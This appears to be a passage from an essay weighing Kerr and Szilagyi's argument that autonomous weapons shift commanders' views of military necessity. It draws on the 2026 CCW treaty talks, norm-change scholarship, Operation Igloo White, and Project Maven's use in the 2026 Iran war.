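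Heffernan blames people who treat the *Terminator* films as forecasts. AI researchers who complain that the Terminator is unrealistic make the same mistake as officials who fear it, because both take it for a prediction about a machine. The company that builds the fatal computer system in the films has military contracts, and the characters repeat that there is "no fate". On that reading, the films are about people who could have chosen differently, which is very close to what Kerr and Szilagyi mean by "evitable".

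Heffernan's reading of the films is persuasive. Her quotations show that officials talk about the Terminator, but not that they would have bought different weapons without the films. Her point about money could also support the other side, since an industry worth billions, with good lobbyists, makes the weapons more likely. She would presumably reply that governments can stop paying for them.

Military planners sometimes use fiction deliberately. In their introduction to the same collection, Bareis and Bächle mention exercises in which invented accounts of the future inform real decisions. They argue that fiction's influence is hard to avoid because the term "autonomous weapon" is so vague that people fill it in with whatever they can imagine. They also warn against assuming that everyone imagines the same thing, since the usual images of killer robots and drone swarms are often American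 and European.

Ingvild Bode and Shimona Mohan followed up that last point by surveying people in India about how familiar they were with four narratives about weaponized AI. Familiarity alone does not show whether a story changed anyone's mind, because people who already worry about robots may be the ones who go to see films about them. To test whether a film changes people's views, a researcher would have to show it to a randomly chosen group and compare their answers about autonomous weapons with those of a group that had not seen it, though even a clear difference might fade within a week.

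A government can also lawfully keep using a weapon that most of its citizens dislike. Public opinion's one possible route into IHL is a passage in Additional Protocol I that refers to "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers, but lawyers disagree about whether that passage alone can make a weapon illegal. And Kerr and Szilagyi's argument is about what commanders and their lawyers come to see as necessary, so a survey of moviegoers would reveal little about it compared with a survey of targeting officers before and after they received a new weapon.

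### Can states still refuse?

The November 2026 conference in Geneva was a fairly direct test of whether states can refrain. Many had wanted more than they got. In October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair one of the conference's committees, proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years to produce a draft treaty by 2028. Seven other countries had asked for a draft in 2027, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. On October 29, 163 countries voted at the United Nations for a resolution on AI weapons.

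But all 128 members of the convention had to agree, and some objected even to the word "negotiate". They settled on two years of work to "elaborate" an instrument, as The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported. The agreement leaves open whether that instrument will be binding. Russia and Israel had joined the United States in opposing binding rules, and Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the convention to cancel some formal meetings, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

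This suggests that several of the states most able to build the weapons do not want to give them up. It is poor evidence that states cannot refrain, because about a hundred of them said they were ready to accept binding limits, and under a consensus rule a single government can stop all the others. Still, a country will find it harder to refrain if its likely enemies have not.

The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the coming talks should work out which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states can regulate instead. If Kerr and Szilagyi are right, this sorting will miss part of the problem, because a robot that obeys IHL would be permitted. Limits on where armies may use the robots, or a cap on strikes set by treaty rather than by the army's own commanders, would address their concern more directly.

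Some observers and former military officials now want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, where no single country could block a treaty. Sharkey recommended this in 2012. He argued that there had been little substantial use of antipersonnel mines or cluster munitions since the treaties against them, even though the United States, Russia and China never signed those treaties.

That record looks worse now. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025. The same year, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty. All five had managed without these mines for years, but they cited the threat from Russia, which had never given up its own.

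## Who has used the argument, and does recent warfare support it?

Few later writers seem to have used Kerr and Szilagyi's argument. The LAWS & War Crimes Project (2019), based in Geneva, only lists the article in a bibliography on autonomous weapons. *Trust or Bust* (2024), a literature review by Cools and Maathuis, is the one study known to cite the article in its own discussion, and it does so for a point in the weapons' favor. A full citation index might well turn up others, since the article has probably been online for more than a decade.

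### A warning cited as an advantage

Kasper Cools of the Belgian Royal Military Academy and Clara Maathuis of the Open University of the Netherlands wanted to know what challenges and opportunities researchers see in autonomous weapons. They searched five academic databases for journal and conference papers published in English between 2013 and 2023, and got 10,354 results. Discarding duplicates and papers with no military subject left 629, from which they chose 45 to analyze in depth. (Their list has 46 entries, because one article about drones appears twice, with a different summary each time.)

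Cools and Maathuis cite Kerr and Szilagyi under the heading of strategic and military advantage, as one of two sources for the statement that autonomous weapons act as "force multipliers", making operations more efficient by doing work that would otherwise take several soldiers.

That is the ordinary military meaning of "force multiplier". Kerr and Szilagyi use "force multiplier of military necessity" to warn that commanders will come to see more strikes as necessary, a problem that more efficient robots would make worse.

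Cools and Maathuis may have read Kerr and Szilagyi correctly. An argument about what robots make possible has to start from what they are good at, and Kerr and Szilagyi surveyed the military advantages in their companion chapter. But Cools and Maathuis cite only those advantages and omit the conclusion. They do the same with Nathan Wood's *The Problem with Killer Robots*, which they cite for the claim that better targeting will spare civilians. Wood grants that claim to argue that such a capable robot has no need to kill.

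Cools and Maathuis, in their discussion of the challenges, treat proportionality mainly as a judgment that programmers don't know how to put into software. Kerr and Szilagyi set that doubt aside. Cools and Maathuis don't discuss the possibility that the judgment itself might change once an army has the weapon.

### How a habit becomes a standard

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions without citing Kerr and Szilagyi. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), the political scientists Bode and Huelss argue that armies can change the standards of acceptable warfare simply by developing, testing and using new weapons. They cite Noel Sharkey's article on the "evitability" of robot warfare, so they knew some of the same literature, but nothing shows that they took the idea from Kerr and Szilagyi.

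Bode and Huelss distinguish what people consider right from what an organization finds useful. They call respect for human rights a fundamental norm. Efficiency and obedience to orders are procedural norms, which tell soldiers how to do their jobs well. Scholars usually assume that governments debate fundamental norms and officials then write procedures to carry them out. Bode and Huelss think procedural norms can also shape fundamental ones. An army adopts a practice because it works, other armies copy it to keep up, and eventually people regard it as the proper way to fight.

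Their main example is the American drone program. Drones kept pilots out of danger, and supporters promoted them as precise and efficient. In a 2013 poll, 75% of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets "deemed a threat to the US". Bode and Huelss argue that the program set precedents for when killing is acceptable, and that other states can now take advantage of them.

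Kerr and Szilagyi need an account of how a perception inside an army becomes a standard outside it, and this supplies one. But the evidence for it is thin. The poll shows that Americans approved of drone strikes, but they might have approved equally of strikes by crewed aircraft. Bode and Huelss themselves attribute part of the program's legitimacy to public acceptance of the "War on Terror", which began before drone strikes became common.

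They also deny that the practice has become customary international law. A practice becomes customary law only if states follow it widely and consistently and believe that the law requires or allows it. A military habit can therefore spread without changing any legal rule. Proportionality may be an exception, because a reasonable commander's expectations come partly from habit.

Militaries do not always choose the more efficient weapon, either. Bode and Huelss point out that armies are built around control and dislike giving it up. The US military canceled several autonomous weapons programs after spending heavily on them.

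Better evidence comes from air defense, where computers have handled parts of targeting for decades. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) draws on detailed studies of these systems. Their operators have less to do than before, but the remaining task is harder. They may have to pick from a list of targets that the computer suggests, or have only a short time to veto an attack. To exercise real control, they would need to understand how the system chooses targets, know what is happening around it, and be able to question its output. According to Bode and colleagues, operators don't meet these conditions.

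No treaty conference agreed to this lower standard of human control. It developed as armies bought and used the equipment, roughly as Kerr and Szilagyi describe. But the change was in how closely people supervise a weapon, which does not show that commanders also began to accept more civilian deaths. A crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile is also in a very different position from a staff officer deciding which trucks to bomb next week.

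Bode and colleagues describe another way a changed view of necessity can affect targeting. An autonomous weapon needs a target profile, which describes what it should attack by features such as weight, engine sound or radar signature. A broader profile will catch more military trucks but will also match some vehicles that nobody meant to attack. If commanders decide that no truck can be allowed through, they have a reason to ask for a broader profile. Programmers might then treat the change as a technical adjustment, although it puts more civilian drivers at risk.

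### An older ambition

In *Double Elevation*, Kalpouzos (2020) does not cite Kerr and Szilagyi but shares their view that technology is not neutral. Kalpouzos also objects to legal scholars who consider only whether a weapon is compatible with existing rules. Kerr and Szilagyi similarly ask in their abstract whether robotic warfare would conform to the norms of IHL or alter them.

Kalpouzos, an international lawyer, sees autonomous weapons as intensifying an old practice. Armies have long used technology to rise above their enemies, by killing from a safe distance, and above themselves, by replacing fallible human judgment with something mechanical. His paper's title refers to these two elevations.

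One of his cases resembles the example of the robots watching every road. In Operation Igloo White, during the Vietnam War, the United States hid sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos to detect vehicle noise, body heat and the smell of urine. The signals went to computer terminals in Thailand, where staff used them to direct aircraft to an area. In 1969 General William Westmoreland, the US Army's chief of staff, predicted battlefields "on which we can destroy anything we locate", and thought the automated battlefield was no more than ten years away.

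The operation was a complete failure, according to a history of Cold War computing that Kalpouzos cites. It is still useful evidence for Kerr and Szilagyi because Westmoreland's ambitions grew with what he expected the technology to do, well before it could do it. If commanders' views of necessity change in the same way, they may begin to shift while a weapon is still in development. The speech does not show that anyone accepted more civilian deaths as a result.

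The history also bears on the objection that the effect Kerr and Szilagyi describe should have appeared with earlier weapons. Kalpouzos offers a possible instance in armed drones, which officials promoted as precise enough to spare civilians. He suggests that where the results fell short, part of the reason may be that the people using such advanced technology felt free to set looser criteria for whom to attack. He refers to "signature strikes", in which the United States attacked people because their behavior fit a pattern, often without knowing who they were. This suggestion is the closest Kalpouzos comes to Kerr and Szilagyi's claim, but he makes it only in passing and qualifies it with "perhaps".

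Kalpouzos would disagree with Kerr and Szilagyi on other points. They suppose for the sake of argument that a robot could comply with IHL. He thinks that writing the law as code destroys what is valuable in it, because judging proportionality means taking responsibility for a choice between lives. He supports this with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument that computers cannot really think without a body and needs like ours, and adds that AI has so far managed only mechanical tasks. That assessment is now out of date, but the point about responsibility does not depend on it. A commander could hand a decision to a very intelligent machine and still be avoiding responsibility for it.

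Kalpouzos also doubts that a ban on killer robots would succeed, and thinks it might cover the wrong systems. Campaigners focus on machines that act alone, while armies are building systems in which a person formally decides but relies on software for nearly everything that goes into the decision. Keeping a human "in the loop" therefore does not guarantee human judgment.

### Maven and the war on Iran

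Kalpouzos's example of such a system was Project Maven, which the US Defense Department set up in 2017 to search drone footage for objects and possible targets. Google worked on it until employee protests led the company to withdraw. At the time, Maven's spokespeople said that people reviewed the software's classifications and that nobody had used it for specific targeting decisions.

By 2026 the military was using Maven for much more. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, supplies the system, which reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time.

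A thousand targets a day is about one every 86 seconds. Schwarz and Renic cite a rate of 80 targets an hour for a single Maven operator. At that rate, one person could have approved all thousand in twelve and a half hours. This fits the part of Kerr and Szilagyi's argument that concerns the number of attacks.

Even here, the figure of 1,000 targets does not show how many the United States would have struck with its older methods, or how many of the extra ones its commanders considered necessary. The United States and its allies bombed hundreds of targets in Iraq in a single day in March 2003, without anything like the current Maven. Air forces also prepare target lists long before a war, and they need enough aircraft and missiles to strike those targets.

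One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had still not released its findings as of a November 2026 Newsweek article. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but outsiders can't establish how much the software contributed without the Pentagon's findings.

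Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). Both statements can be true, and together they illustrate Kalpouzos's concern. We can know that a person approved a target without knowing how much time the person had or whether the information on the screen was reliable.

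Minab is weak evidence for Kerr and Szilagyi. If the military relied on old information and did not realize it was attacking a school full of children, it misidentified the target. Their argument about necessity concerns attacks in which the commander has correct information and decides that the target is worth the expected deaths. Minab would support it only if investigators found that commanders had expected children to be there and had approved the strike because they now valued such targets more highly, and none of the reported causes suggests this.

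If the pace of the campaign left too little time to check the target, Minab would support a different objection, that faster targeting leads to more mistakes. That objection is serious, but better software or a slower pace could resolve it.

The total number of strikes also doesn't show that the legal standard loosened. American lawyers could have applied the same test to every target as they would have ten years earlier, and approved more attacks only because Maven found more lawful targets, or they could have become more permissive. Either would produce a high total, and the public figures don't show which happened.

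Maven is also not a fully autonomous weapon if a person approves each target. Shany and Shereshevsky treat autonomous weapons separately from other AI that armies already use extensively, and ask how far objections to autonomous weapons apply to it. Conclusions about this other AI may not apply to autonomous weapons either, because a weapon that attacks without approval might behave quite differently from software that makes recommendations. Removing the human approver would eliminate one limit on the number of strikes, but the supply of missiles would still limit them.

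Evidence from weapons that may have acted alone is scarce. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya, and many journalists called this the first use of an autonomous weapon in battle. The manufacturer's chief executive replied that the drone cannot select and attack a target "unless an operator pushes the button". Bode and colleagues observe that outsiders have difficulty verifying which mode such a weapon was in. Even a confirmed autonomous attack in Libya would not show whether the commanders who sent the drones had come to see more killing as necessary.
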